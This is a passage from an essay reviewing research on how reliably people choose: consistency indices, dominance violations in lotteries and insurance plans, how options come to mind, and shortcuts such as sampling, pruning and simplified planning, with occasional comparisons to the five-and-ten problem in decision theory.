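In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested the consistency of choices made by 1,182 adults in the Netherlands, drawn from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red account. They knew that a computer would pick one account at random and that only the points in that account would count. The exchange rate between blue and red points changed from round to round.

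Suppose in one round Ben can use his whole budget to get 100 blue points, 50 red points, or any mixture on the straight line between those limits. He takes 20 blue and 40 red, although 40 blue and 20 red would have used only 80% of the budget. In another round the limits are 50 blue or 100 red, and he takes 40 blue and 20 red, although 20 blue and 40 red would have used only 80%. If Ben prefers more points to fewer, no single ranking of the mixtures explains both choices.

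The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how serious such contradictions are. To calculate it, one shrinks all of a person's budgets by the same proportion until no choice contradicts another. The index is the fraction of the budgets that remains, so a person whose choices never conflict has an index of 1. Ben's index is 0.8, because at 80% of his budgets he would no longer have had budget to spare after choosing the mixture he passed up in each round.

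The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so their budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. Among the real participants, 22.8% had no contradictions and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold some economists use for "close enough". In an earlier laboratory version with 50 rounds, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

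Consistency is a lenient standard because it allows any preferences. Ben's first choice was a mistake even by itself. Either colour was equally likely to count, so 20 blue and 40 red gave him an even chance of 20 or 40 points. For the same budget he could have had 40 blue and 30 red, and an even chance of 30 or 40. To catch mistakes of this kind, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the colours and their prices swapped, and calculated the index again. The average fell to 0.733, so people look noticeably less reliable when the test includes dominance.

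The index seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Among 517 households, wealth was about 18% higher when the person who managed the finances was one standard deviation more consistent, after the researchers allowed for income, education and other differences. The figure barely changed when they added further controls, such as income in earlier years, but the correlation doesn't prove that better choices made people richer.

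### Slips and circular preferences

Some inconsistency in people's choices is noise. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, offered people the same pair of lotteries more than once within a few minutes. In a group of 402 people who received no training, 95 (24%) changed their choice between two of these occasions, with only one other choice in between.

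If a person has a stable preference but slips with probability e on each occasion, the two answers differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A switching rate of 24% therefore implies that e is about 14%. The pair was difficult, so people may slip less often on ordinary choices. Still, a single bad choice is weak evidence of what a person prefers.

Noise also complicates an old dispute about circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a person really had these preferences, someone could keep charging them a little for each swap indefinitely. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. Participants tended to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take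 the larger prize, but they tended to take the better odds when choosing between the two extremes. Tversky had screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most prone to circular choices, so his results show that such choices occur, but not how common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that circular majorities don't require circular preferences. Suppose a person's ranking varies, and is A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B with equal probability. Each ranking is orderly, but over many trials the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. If people always have some orderly ranking, these three proportions can add up to at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues found that nearly all of their participants' choices, and most of the older data they re-examined, were compatible with such limits.

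However, passing this test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are orderly. For example, someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the reverse the other half, would choose each option in a pair equally often and pass easily. It seems safest to conclude that a few people have circular preferences in specially designed sets of gambles, and that most apparent cycles come from variation.

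### When dominance is hard to see

The most striking failures concern dominance itself. Michael Birnbaum found a recipe for pairs of lotteries in which most people choose the worse one. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used this pair, with 20 tickets in each lottery and one ticket drawn at random:

| | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouped display | 18 tickets win £96; 1 wins £14; 1 wins £12 | 17 tickets win £96; 1 wins £90; 2 win £12 |
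| Split display | 17 win £96; 1 wins £96; 1 wins £14; 1 wins £12 | 17 win £96; 1 wins £90; 1 wins £12; 1 wins £12 |

The two rows describe the same lotteries. In the split display, anyone can compare the prizes from left to right and see that the better lottery never pays less. In the grouped display, the worse lottery appears to have two good prizes and one bad one, and the better lottery one good prize and two bad ones.

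In the first experiment, 68% of people chose the worse lottery from the grouped display, and 71% did so for a second, similarly built pair. Only 18% of a separate group chose the worse lottery from the split display. Slips at the rate found in repeated choices could account for most of that 18%, but we can't check this because each person in the group chose only once.

Slips cannot explain how people chose in the grouped display. If all 402 people in the untrained group had preferred the better lottery and slipped 14% of the time, about eight would have chosen the worse one on both occasions compared above, but 219 did.

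The three researchers disagreed beforehand about whether training would help. They showed people an animation that switched between the grouped and split displays, and required at least six switches before the next choice. Across the two training groups in the first experiment, the share choosing the worse lottery fell by only 11 percentage points; 166 people changed to the better lottery, but 92 changed to the worse one. In a second experiment, with 1,998 people, the effect relative to the untrained group was almost identical.

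People do not seem to choose the worse lottery knowingly. In one group of 395, 305 people chose it before training, and 294 of them said it was more likely to give the better outcome. Some may have misunderstood the question, since almost half the group failed to identify the lottery more likely to win in another pair. Allowing people to say they were indifferent changed little, because only 17 of 401 did so before training.

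Birnbaum proposes that people treat each line of a lottery as a separate branch with its own weight, so splitting a branch in two increases its total influence. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015) instead attribute such choices to the features that stand out in each display. In both theories, the error comes from how people represent the lotteries. An ideal agent that worked out the probability of each prize would get the same answer from both displays.

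Measured by results, however, this mistake is very small. The better lottery pays £87.70 on average and the worse one £87.30, so the majority gives up 40p, less than half of one per cent. A formal agent that takes the $5 gives up half of what it could have had.

### Dominated choices with real money

People can also make expensive mistakes about dominance when they choose health insurance. A deductible is the amount patients must pay before the insurer starts to pay. Suppose two plans are otherwise identical, but lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 costs an extra $600 a year in premiums. The lower deductible is then worse however ill an employee becomes, because a healthy employee who chooses it loses $600, and a very ill one saves $500 on treatment but still loses $100 overall.

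In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied 23,894 employees of a large American firm whose health plans differed only in premiums and in how they shared costs. The firm priced the plans so that nearly every one with a lower deductible was dominated in this way. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and their extra spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Most of them did not switch to a better plan the following year. Follow-up experiments with hypothetical plans suggested that people chose badly mainly because they didn't understand how the insurance worked, rather than because the menu was long.

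That finding makes it less clear whether these employees were unreliable in the sense used here. They could see the prices, but an employee who doesn't know what a deductible is arguably lacks information needed to compare the plans. Birnbaum's lotteries are a clearer case, because people can compare them just by reading and counting.

The firm was not unusual. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor examined a survey of American employers that offered both a high-deductible and a lower-deductible plan. They estimate that the high-deductible plan dominated the other at roughly half of these firms. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) connects such choices with another well-documented puzzle, in which employees pass up money that their employer would add to their pension savings. This looks even more like refusing free money, although an employee who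 is short of cash this month may have a good reason not to save.

### Does the laboratory make people look worse than they are?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have long argued that laboratory errors give a misleading picture of human judgement. In their view, a way of choosing is good or bad only relative to an environment, and people's simple methods suit the environments where they normally use them. An experimenter can make almost any such method fail by designing a problem it doesn't suit. Gigerenzer also argued that many errors arise because experimenters present chances as percentages, and that people reason much better when they see counts, such as "18 out of 20".

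Showing the chances as counts doesn't prevent these violations, since the lotteries in the table already display them as numbers of tickets. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also describe earlier studies by Birnbaum and others that presented the chances as text, pie charts, bar charts, frequencies or lists. These changes had minimal effects, while splitting the branches had a large one. So Gigerenzer is right that the display matters a great deal, but the one he recommended doesn't help much with this problem. Education helps somewhat, though Birnbaum still found violation rates of about 50% among people with doctorates, compared with about 70% among high school graduates.

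The objection that the problems were specially built is stronger. Birnbaum designed his recipe to produce violations, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often people choose a dominated option in daily life. Measuring that would require sampling choices from ordinary life, which none of these studies did. The Dutch experiment is less open to this objection because a computer drew the budget lines at random. Its participants still fell well short of full consistency, although their task, dividing points between coloured accounts, is unlike most everyday choices.

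Health insurance is harder for the ecological defence to explain, because it involves real money and employees face the choice every year. Gigerenzer's supporters could plausibly reply that insurance is a recent invention and that employees learn little from their choices, since they never see what they would have paid under the other plan. But if every failure counts as evidence that the surroundings were unfamiliar, no failure could refute the defence. Its supporters need to specify which surroundings are familiar before anyone looks at how well people choose in them.

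### What kind of mistakes people make

People choose reliably when they can easily represent the comparison between their options, and much less reliably when they can't. Most of the errors above come from how people represent the options. In the lottery experiment, changing only the display cut the share of bad choices from about 70% to 18%. The prizes and chances stayed the same, and presumably so did the participants' beliefs about themselves.

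A clearer display would not help the agent in the five-and-ten problem, because its error is in reasoning about itself. People who choose the worse lottery seem to have a false belief about the lottery, and nothing in these experiments suggests that they inferred it from a prediction that they would reject the better one.

A few human errors are closer to the formal agent's. Some people avoid a good option for years after one bad experience with it, and some choose an act because it would be a sign of good news. Because of these cases, the claim is about "most errors" rather than "all".

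The claim would be doubtful if people often chose the dominated option even when the comparison was obvious, the stakes were real and repeated choices had ruled out slips. That would show that representation isn't the main cause, but not that self-prediction is. To test self-prediction directly, an experimenter could keep the options and the display fixed and change only what participants expect themselves to do, for example by showing them a credible forecast of their own choice. If people then expected less from an option merely because they were forecast to reject it, and rejected it for that reason, they would be making the same kind of mistake as the formal agent. The forecast would have to carry no information about the option itself, because people are often sensible to think less of a restaurant when they learn that they will later avoid it.

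## How do a few good options come to mind?

People who compare lotteries or insurance plans are given a list of options, but someone deciding what to cook for dinner has to think of her own. She knows hundreds of dishes, yet three or four come to mind within a few seconds, and most of them are reasonable. These few are her consideration set, the options a person thinks about before choosing. Comparing four dishes is easy. Explaining how those four come to mind is harder, because checking every dish she knows to see whether it deserved attention would be exhaustive enumeration again.

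*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines an option as a mental representation of a candidate for action. Suppose a tourist in Amsterdam thinks of visiting the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, not knowing that it will be closed. The visit is one of her options, although she can't carry it out. Something she could easily do but never thinks of is not an option for her, so she can't choose it. The idealised formal agent doesn't have to think of options, because it has the complete set from the start.

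### Two kinds of value

Morris, Phillips and colleagues proposed in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021) that people use cached value to think of options and context-specific value to choose among them. An act's cached value is a stored average of how good it has been in the past, whatever the present circumstances. If a cook's steaks usually turn out well, steak has a high cached value for her, even when her guest is a vegetarian. She works out its context-specific value from what she knows about the present situation, and with this guest it is very low. Looking up a cached value takes almost no effort, while working out a context-specific one takes thought.

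In Morris and colleagues' model, these two kinds of value work in sequence. First, K of the N possible acts come to mind, each with a probability proportional to its cached value. The person then chooses one of the K, with a probability proportional to its context-specific value. The cook may well think of steak, but she will probably reject it as soon as she remembers her guest. Neuroscientists usually treat the two kinds of value as competing for control of behaviour instead, with habit on one side and planning on the other.

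### What the shortcut saves

Morris and colleagues simulated agents with 1,000 possible acts and 1,025 units of time. Performing an act takes 25 units, working out its context-specific value takes 1, and consulting cached values takes none. An agent that evaluates every act spends 1,000 units thinking and 25 acting, so it makes a single excellent choice. An agent that acts purely on habit spends no time thinking, so it makes 1,025 / 25 = 41 choices. An agent that evaluates five acts per choice (K = 5) spends 5 + 25 = 30 units on each, so it makes 34 choices.

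In the simulation, the agents followed a simpler rule than the one in the model. They took the K acts with the highest cached values and then chose whichever of these had the highest context-specific value. Both kinds of value came from bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researchers varied the correlation between them. For a correlation of 0.5, one can work out roughly what each kind of agent would earn:

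| Agent | Acts evaluated per choice | Choices | Average value of chosen act | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit only | 0 | 41 | 1.62 | 66 |
| Best five by cached value | 5 | 34 | 2.45 | 83 |
| Five at random | 5 | 34 | 1.16 | 40 |
| Full evaluation | 1,000 | 1 | 3.24 | 3 |

The agent that considers five good candidates does best, though each act it chooses is worth only about three-quarters as much as the best one available. It makes up for this loss by choosing much more often. In Morris and colleagues' own results, the best number of candidates to consider (K) was between 2 and 12 whenever the correlation between past and present value was imperfect. When the correlation was perfect, habit alone was best, because past value then predicts present value exactly.

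The shortcut's advantage depends on the situation. If acts are quick and the past is a good guide, an agent earns more by acting on habit than by stopping to think. If there are only 20 possible acts and each takes 100 units to perform, evaluating all of them works nearly as well as the shortcut. Morris and colleagues also say they were not simulating once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college. This matters because an agent with only one choice to make gains nothing from being able to make the 34 choices shown in the table.

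The simulation also generously assumes that every agent starts with an accurate cached value for each of its 1,000 acts and can instantly find the highest of these values. Picking the best five out of a thousand is itself a search, but the simulation treats it as requiring no computation. Perhaps a brain can do it with little effort, with many associations competing at once, but the model doesn't explain how.

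### Dinner after dental surgery

Morris and colleagues tested their idea in nine experiments and analysed data from 3,972 people. To separate the two kinds of value, they needed situations in which people's usual favourites might be poor choices. In the first experiment, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and that their doctor had told them to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook themselves for dinner. They then listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each food in general and how good it would be that night.

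Among the 185 people analysed, 66% of the foods that came to mind were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. For value that night, only 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below it. People would be unlikely to think of so many unsuitable foods if they had simply searched their memories for soft, dry, seedless dishes. The foods they chose were much better, with 85% above the midpoint for value that night and only 3% below it. The researchers found no sign that, once a food had come to mind, liking it in general made people more likely to choose it.

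A simpler explanation for the 66% is that people may just know more foods they like than foods they dislike, so that even a random selection would contain mostly foods they like. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody knows all the foods each participant could have thought of.

Morris and colleagues therefore switched to the months of the year, a complete list of twelve. They randomly assigned each month a value from 1 to 12 points, and participants learned these values by making 132 choices between pairs of months. Participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (the best answer is May). The researchers told participants that the points had nothing to do with this task, but months with more points still came to mind more often.

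This is better evidence than the dinners, but the effect is much smaller. In the first experiment with months, each extra point raised the odds that a month came to mind by about 3%. By that trend, the odds for a 12-point month were about 40% higher than for a 1-point month. The effect also appeared in two repetitions. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, it was detectable when the months earned points but not when they lost points. People also thought of the very worst months more often than the trend predicts, perhaps because extremes stand out.

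People find it hard to reverse the tendency. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues asked some participants which meal they would least want someone to cook for them, and others which they would most want. Participants searching for a bad meal thought of liked meals more than six times as often as those searching for a good meal thought of disliked ones. If cached value were just another feature to search by, like the price of a car, people should be able to look for low values as easily as high ones. A version that used months instead of meals gave results in the same direction, but they were significant in only one of its two rounds of data.

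All nine experiments rely on people's reports of what they remember thinking. The 599 participants in a pilot study reported considering an average of 3.7 foods, and more when they had longer to decide, so the reports are at least plausible. But people may more easily remember considering a favourite dish than one they rarely eat, which would make cached value look more important than it is. Asking people to report each thought as it occurs would reduce the problem, but Morris and colleagues avoided this because it might change how people decide.

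### Options that people like but don't recall

People sometimes fail to think of things they would happily choose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, studied how this affects choices among products such as fast food, running shoes and fruit. Of their 2,811 participants, some chose from a menu of 12 to 14 items and others typed in an answer without a menu. Some well-known items, such as McDonald's and apples, were chosen more often without the menu. Another 256 people listed as many items of each kind as they could, and their lists confirmed that these items tended to be the easiest to recall.

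Zhang and colleagues' model combines memory with preference. Let m be a possible set of items that someone recalls. The probability of choosing item i without a menu is then:

P(i) ∝ Σ P(m) × P(i | m)

The sum runs over all possible sets m. P(m) is the probability of recalling exactly that set, and P(i | m) is the probability of choosing i from it. Suppose 70% of people who think of both a noodle bar and a burger chain choose the noodle bar. If everyone recalls the burger chain but only half recall the noodle bar, the noodle bar gets 0.5 × 70% = 35% of the choices. Showing everyone a list of both would double the noodle bar's share to 70% without changing anyone's tastes.

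The researchers estimated the recall probabilities from the lists and the preferences from the menu choices. They then predicted what the people without a menu would choose, without adjusting the model to fit those people's choices. On average, these predictions accounted for 94% of the variation in how popular the items were. Predictions from preferences alone accounted for 69%, and predictions from memory alone for 53%. Predictions that assumed people take the first item they recall accounted for 22%. The model predicts how many people in a group will choose an apple, but it doesn't predict which fruits a particular person will think of.

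Memory and cached value may also overlap. In every category, people tended to prefer the items that were easier to recall, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.84. People might recall things more easily because they like them, or come to like what they often encounter. Morris and colleagues' experiment with months is better evidence that value itself affects what comes to mind, because the points were random. Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that value isn't enough, since people often failed to recall items that were popular on the menu.

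### Likelihood and relevance

Some psychologists think what comes to mind depends on how common things are as well as how good they are. In *How we know what not to think* (2019), Phillips, Morris and Cushman review earlier research and conclude that the acts people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues apply a similar idea to quantities, such as the hours of television watched in a day. On this view, someone who thinks people usually watch four hours and ought to watch two will tend to think of a number in between.

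*Inverse option generation*, a preprint on what people infer from each other's ideas, has an example that helps to separate the influence of what is common from that of what is good. A friend planning dinner for a vegetarian couple mentions pizza, burritos and penne alfredo. Pizza and burritos are common enough to come to anyone's mind, but mentioning the penne suggests that the friend especially loves it. To study how this thinking develops in childhood, Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz (2025), in *The development of the "first thing that comes to mind"*, tested whether children combine what is common with what is good, as adults do. Their participants were 397 children aged 4 to 9 and 189 adults.

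How often a person has chosen something seems to matter less. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues compared months that were all worth 8 points. Participants had chosen half of these months about 13 times each and the other half about 6 times each. The researchers detected no difference in how often the two groups of months later came to mind. With real foods, how often people ate something had a small effect, much weaker than that of how much they liked it.

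*What comes to mind?* (Mills and Phillips, 2022) poses a more serious challenge to the role of value. When people think of crimes, they probably think of murder before jaywalking, although jaywalking is much less bad. Mills and Phillips propose that people search by the features that matter most for the kind of thing they are thinking about. For meals, those features are closely connected with how good the meal is, while for zoo animals they include how striking the animal is.

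To test this, Mills and Phillips asked people to list members of seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables. They identified the features that best predicted which members came to mind, then gave other people 30 seconds to list members with a particular feature. The features that predicted what came to mind also tended to be easy to search by, with a correlation of 0.61. But the participants were only listing things, so value could still have a special role when people are deciding what to do. The results with months suggest that it does, since points are not a natural feature of a month.

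### Is it better to think of more options?

Athletes often have to act on the first thing they think of. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) describes a study of handball players by Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab. The players' first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and players who came up with more options made poorer and less consistent choices. Gary Klein and his colleagues found that the first moves that chess players thought of also tended to be better than later ones, though even experienced players missed some of the best moves.

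Handball players did well by taking the first option that came to mind, but that rule poorly predicted what Zhang and colleagues' shoppers chose. In the simulation, fewer options were worth considering when the past predicted the present better, which may explain the difference. A trained player often meets similar situations and has hardly any time to think. The shoppers had no time limit, and the brand they recalled first was often just the most famous.

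Del Missier and colleagues also gave 141 students three open problems: how to ease parking in a city centre, how to raise money for a charity and how to save energy at home. Students who thought of more options had a better best option in two of the problems, and a worse average option in two. Thinking of more options therefore helps someone who can tell which is best, but it also adds more bad options to choose from. The effects on the students' final choices were small.

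### Plans that rule options out

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a person's existing intentions limit the options she considers, because she sets aside whatever is incompatible with them. Someone who intends to spend Friday in Paris will not normally consider Friday's parties in London. As Kalis and colleagues explain, Bratman thinks of plans as structures of commitments directed at a goal. Plans also lead people to narrower questions. In an example from Kalis and colleagues, a person who has decided to rent a holiday cottage then asks where to rent it, and no longer has to think about cruises.

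This kind of filter doesn't require any estimate of how good the excluded options are. The traveller knows that she won't be at the London party, but she doesn't infer that it would be dull. If her train is cancelled, she can think about the party with an open mind. But the formal agent in the five-and-ten problem uses the fact that it won't take the $10 to reach a bad estimate of what taking it would be worth. Bratman's account shows how people could know what they are going to do without letting that distort their view of the alternatives, although he wasn't writing about the five-and-ten problem. A person may still distort that view by inventing reasons why the party would have been bad.

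The filter can exclude a better option, since the party might have been better than Paris. People can miss out in a similar way when a good option doesn't come to mind. Someone who would have picked the noodle bar from a list, but didn't recall it, knew enough to make the better choice and still didn't make it. This is a failure of reliable choice, and experiments that list the options for people can't detect it.

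### What consideration sets leave unexplained

Consideration sets do little for a person with only two banknotes in front of her, since both will come to mind. Cached values come from past outcomes, so if taking the larger sum has always gone well, it keeps its high cached value whatever she predicts she will do today. But Morris and colleagues found that cached values mostly affect which options people think of and have little influence on which one they then choose. Cached values could therefore keep the $10 in her consideration set without ensuring that she judges it correctly. That depends on how she works out context-specific values, and she has to take shortcuts there too, because nobody can follow all the consequences of even one act.

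The biggest gap is in explaining how people think of acts they have never tried. A cached value is an average of past experience, so an untried act doesn't have one. The simulation doesn't address this problem because every act starts with an accurate cached value. The experiments mostly don't address it either, since they used familiar meals and months whose point values participants had just learned. Yet people do think of new things to do, including some of their most important choices, such as a first job or a first house.

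An act that a person has never tried may come to mind because similar acts have gone well. Someone who has never made leek soup may think of it because she has enjoyed other soups. This would work only if she groups acts usefully. The same dinner could count as "soup", "something with leeks" or "a recipe from my sister", and each description groups it with different past successes and failures. Morris and colleagues' model starts with a list of separate acts and has no rule for grouping them.

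People may also build new options out of familiar parts. Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, criticises Kalis and colleagues for defining options without explaining where they come from. He proposes that people store actions, objects and places as points in a network, with links showing how likely one is to follow another. A person generates an option by following a path through the network, as if running through a possible sequence of events. The path can join familiar steps in an order she has never tried, and she can judge it by the values of the points along it. Kolodny presents this as an untested proposal.

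Del Missier and colleagues' results suggest that people need more than recall to think of options. The researchers also asked the students to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick. Students who thought of more uses also thought of more options in the three problems. After the researchers allowed for memory, reasoning, verbal fluency and knowledge of the topic, this skill accounted for another 14% to 19% of the differences between students. Remembering past successes may be enough to choose dinner, but it seems to help much less when someone has to raise money for a charity for the first time.

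## How do people judge an option without working out all its consequences?

In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough rather than look for the best one. In one of his examples, a person selling a house decides on an acceptable price and sells when an offer reaches it.

Suppose Carla is looking for a flat. She scores flats from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and she deducts 2 points from her final result for each viewing. If she takes the first flat that scores at least 80, on average she views five flats and chooses one that scores 90, which leaves her 80 points after the deduction. A standard of 60 would leave her 75 points on average. A standard of 95 would leave her only 57.5, because she would need about 20 viewings. No other way of searching gives a better average result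 here than a standard of 80.

Carla can set the right standard only because she knows how the scores are distributed. A badly chosen standard can be useless. For example, Fallenstein's satisficer might take the $5 if its threshold is too low. Carla can also score a flat just by looking at it. Satisficing reduces the number of options she has to judge, but it doesn't explain how she judges one. To do that, she could imagine only a few of the possible outcomes, look only part of the way ahead, or ignore most of the situation.

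### Imagining only a few outcomes

In *One and Done* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues calculated how many outcomes a person should imagine before choosing. They call each imagined outcome a sample, and assume that people imagine each outcome roughly in proportion to how likely they think it is.

Suppose Dev is playing a driving game in which he repeatedly chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge is the better route, and it comes out faster in 70% of the traffic conditions he might imagine. If he imagines one and acts on it, he picks the bridge with probability 0.7. If he imagines three and goes with the majority, the probability is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Each sample takes one unit of time, so thinking longer leaves him time for fewer trips:

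| Samples per trip | Chance of picking the better route | Good choices per 1,000 units, if a trip takes 10 | Good choices per 1,000 units, if a trip takes 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 63.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 43.9 | 8.3 |

One sample is best for short trips. Three samples are better than one when a trip takes more than about 15.7 units, and 11 are best when it takes 100 units.

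The table shows how often Dev picks the better route. Vul and colleagues instead count how often he picks the route that turns out faster. Extra thought helps less by this measure, because even the better route is slower 30% of the time. Dev succeeds on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trips with one sample and 61% with three, and he would succeed on only 70% with unlimited thought. Taking three samples is then better than taking one only when a trip takes more than about 33.5 units.

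Dev may not know how strongly his beliefs favour one route. If every strength is equally likely, he succeeds 50% of the time by guessing, 67% with one sample, 70% with three and 75% with perfect calculation. The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Vul and colleagues found that if a mistake loses as much as a success gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They speculate that a ratio of acting time to sampling time near ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks. The ratio is enormous for someone buying a house, so by the same calculation they should think for much longer.

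People's answers often look as if they come from very few samples. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The group's median answer was close to the ideal prediction, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei suggested instead that each person knows about very few cakes. Vul and colleagues replied that when someone guesses the same quantity twice, the guesses differ more if more time passes between them. This suggests that people imagine new cases, although small and changing memories might produce a similar pattern.

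People also seem to think harder when more is at stake. If one lever pays off on 70% of trials and another on the remaining 30%, the best strategy is always to pull the first. People often pull it only about 70% of the time, just as they would if they took one sample per choice. Vul and colleagues analysed 25 experiments of this kind and estimated how many samples people took per choice in each. The estimates were higher where choosing well was worth more money, with a correlation of 0.61. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and the estimates assume that people choose by sampling.

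Judging an option from a few imagined outcomes is dangerous when one rare outcome matters more than all the others. In Russian roulette, the gun fires with probability 1/6, so someone who imagines three attempts has a (5/6)³ = 58% chance of never imagining the shot. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probabilities warrant. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* similarly proposes that the extra weight people give to memorable extremes might be a rational use of limited time. Someone who imagines the shot half the time would need to correct for this by giving each imagined shot a third of the weight she otherwise would, or she would greatly overestimate the danger. She also has to recognise which outcomes are extreme before she can imagine them more often.

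Vul and colleagues assume that every sample comes from exactly the right distribution, and they acknowledge that producing even one may take a lot of calculation. Sampling also doesn't protect an agent from spurious counterfactuals, however many samples it takes. The agent in the cosmic-ray example goes right only when it is damaged, so whenever it imagines going right, it imagines a damaged agent coming to harm.

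### Looking only part of the way ahead

Plans quickly become too numerous to check. With two possible moves at each step, there are 256 ways to make eight moves. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people save effort by pruning, which means ignoring whatever follows an unpromising step.

In one experiment, 46 participants used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, each key always led to the same next box. Every move had a fixed payoff: a gain of 20p or 140p, a loss of 20p, or a large loss. The large loss was 140p, 100p or 70p, depending on the participant's group. After learning the layout, participants had to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. In the 140p group, there was always a route that avoided the large loss and earned at least as much as any route through it, so ignoring everything beyond the large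 loss did not reduce their earnings. In the other groups, the best route sometimes went through the large loss to a 140p gain.

Huys and colleagues modelled pruning as a chance of stopping at each step and treating the rest of the route as worth nothing:

value of a move = immediate payoff + (1 − chance of stopping) × value of the best continuation

Suppose one route loses 70p and then gains 140p, for a total of 70p, while another gains 20p twice, for a total of 40p. If a person stops looking ahead half the time after a large loss and a fifth of the time after anything else, the first route seems to be worth −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0p and the second 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36p, so she chooses the second even though it earns less.

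The researchers' best model also included an attraction to boxes that had usually paid well. It matched 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that searched every sequence to the end. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated chance of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than after other payoffs. Participants also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after the researchers allowed for this.

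People did not prune less when it cost them more. Huys and colleagues compare this to the reflex that keeps pigeons pecking at a light that signals food, even when each peck cancels the food. In the group whose large loss was 70p, participants would accept that loss in a three-move problem to reach the gain behind it, but they tended to avoid the same three moves when these came later in a five-move problem.

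These participants had false beliefs about the better option, a mistake people seem to avoid in the five-and-ten problem. But they went wrong because they stopped looking once they had a loss, not because they predicted that they wouldn't take the better option and inferred from this that it was bad.

People can also save effort by considering fewer options at each step. A traveller choosing from ten countries, ten cities in each and ten restaurants in each city has 1,000 possible trips. If she considers only two options at each stage, she has eight. Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021), in *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, calculated that considering about two options per stage is usually best for a planner who can examine only a few possibilities, because it lets her look further ahead. When good outcomes were rare and the planner could examine very little,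 considering more options at the early stages was better, but usually only slightly. Their planner has to decide what to examine before learning anything about it, whereas a traveller can drop a country as soon as she reads something off-putting.

In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues studied planners who can respond to what they find. In this kind of analysis, researchers work out which strategy makes the best use of limited time and computation, including what thinking itself uses up, and then compare people with that strategy. To follow people's planning step by step, the researchers had them do part of it on a screen.

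In a later version of the task, participants chose a three-step route through a web containing 16 hidden payoffs. Each was −10, −5, 5 or 10, with equal probability. Participants could click to reveal a payoff, but then had to wait three seconds. Suppose one route is certain to be worth 5 points, while another is worth 0 plus one hidden payoff. Revealing that payoff improves the choice only if it is 10, which has a probability of 1/4 and adds 5 points. The click therefore adds 1.25 points on average, and a participant should click only if that gain matters more to them than avoiding the wait.

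Callaway and colleagues found that the resource-rational strategy predicted people's planning better than earlier models did, and that it captured how people adapted to differently structured problems. In the later experiments, they compared people with 48 simpler strategies, which combined three orders of search with rules such as pruning and satisficing. No single simpler strategy explained people's planning across the different problems. But people departed from the resource-rational strategy too, most noticeably by tending to inspect steps in the order they would take them.

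Oddly, these participants adapted so well when those who pruned did not. Perhaps people adjust more easily when they can see the payoffs and feel the delay after each click than when they have to search a memorised layout in their heads. If so, the click experiments may make ordinary planning look more flexible than it is.

### Leaving most of the situation out

A person can also plan with a model that leaves things out. Someone crossing a living room needs to think about the coffee table in her way, but can ignore the bookcase behind her. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give a formula for how good such a simplified model is:

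value of the model = result of using its plan in the real situation − number of causes and effects in the model

Suppose a person loses one point for each step through a maze and one point for each wall they include in their mental model of it. If ignoring a certain wall would add five steps to their route, that wall is worth including. A wall in a corner that nobody would enter is best left out.

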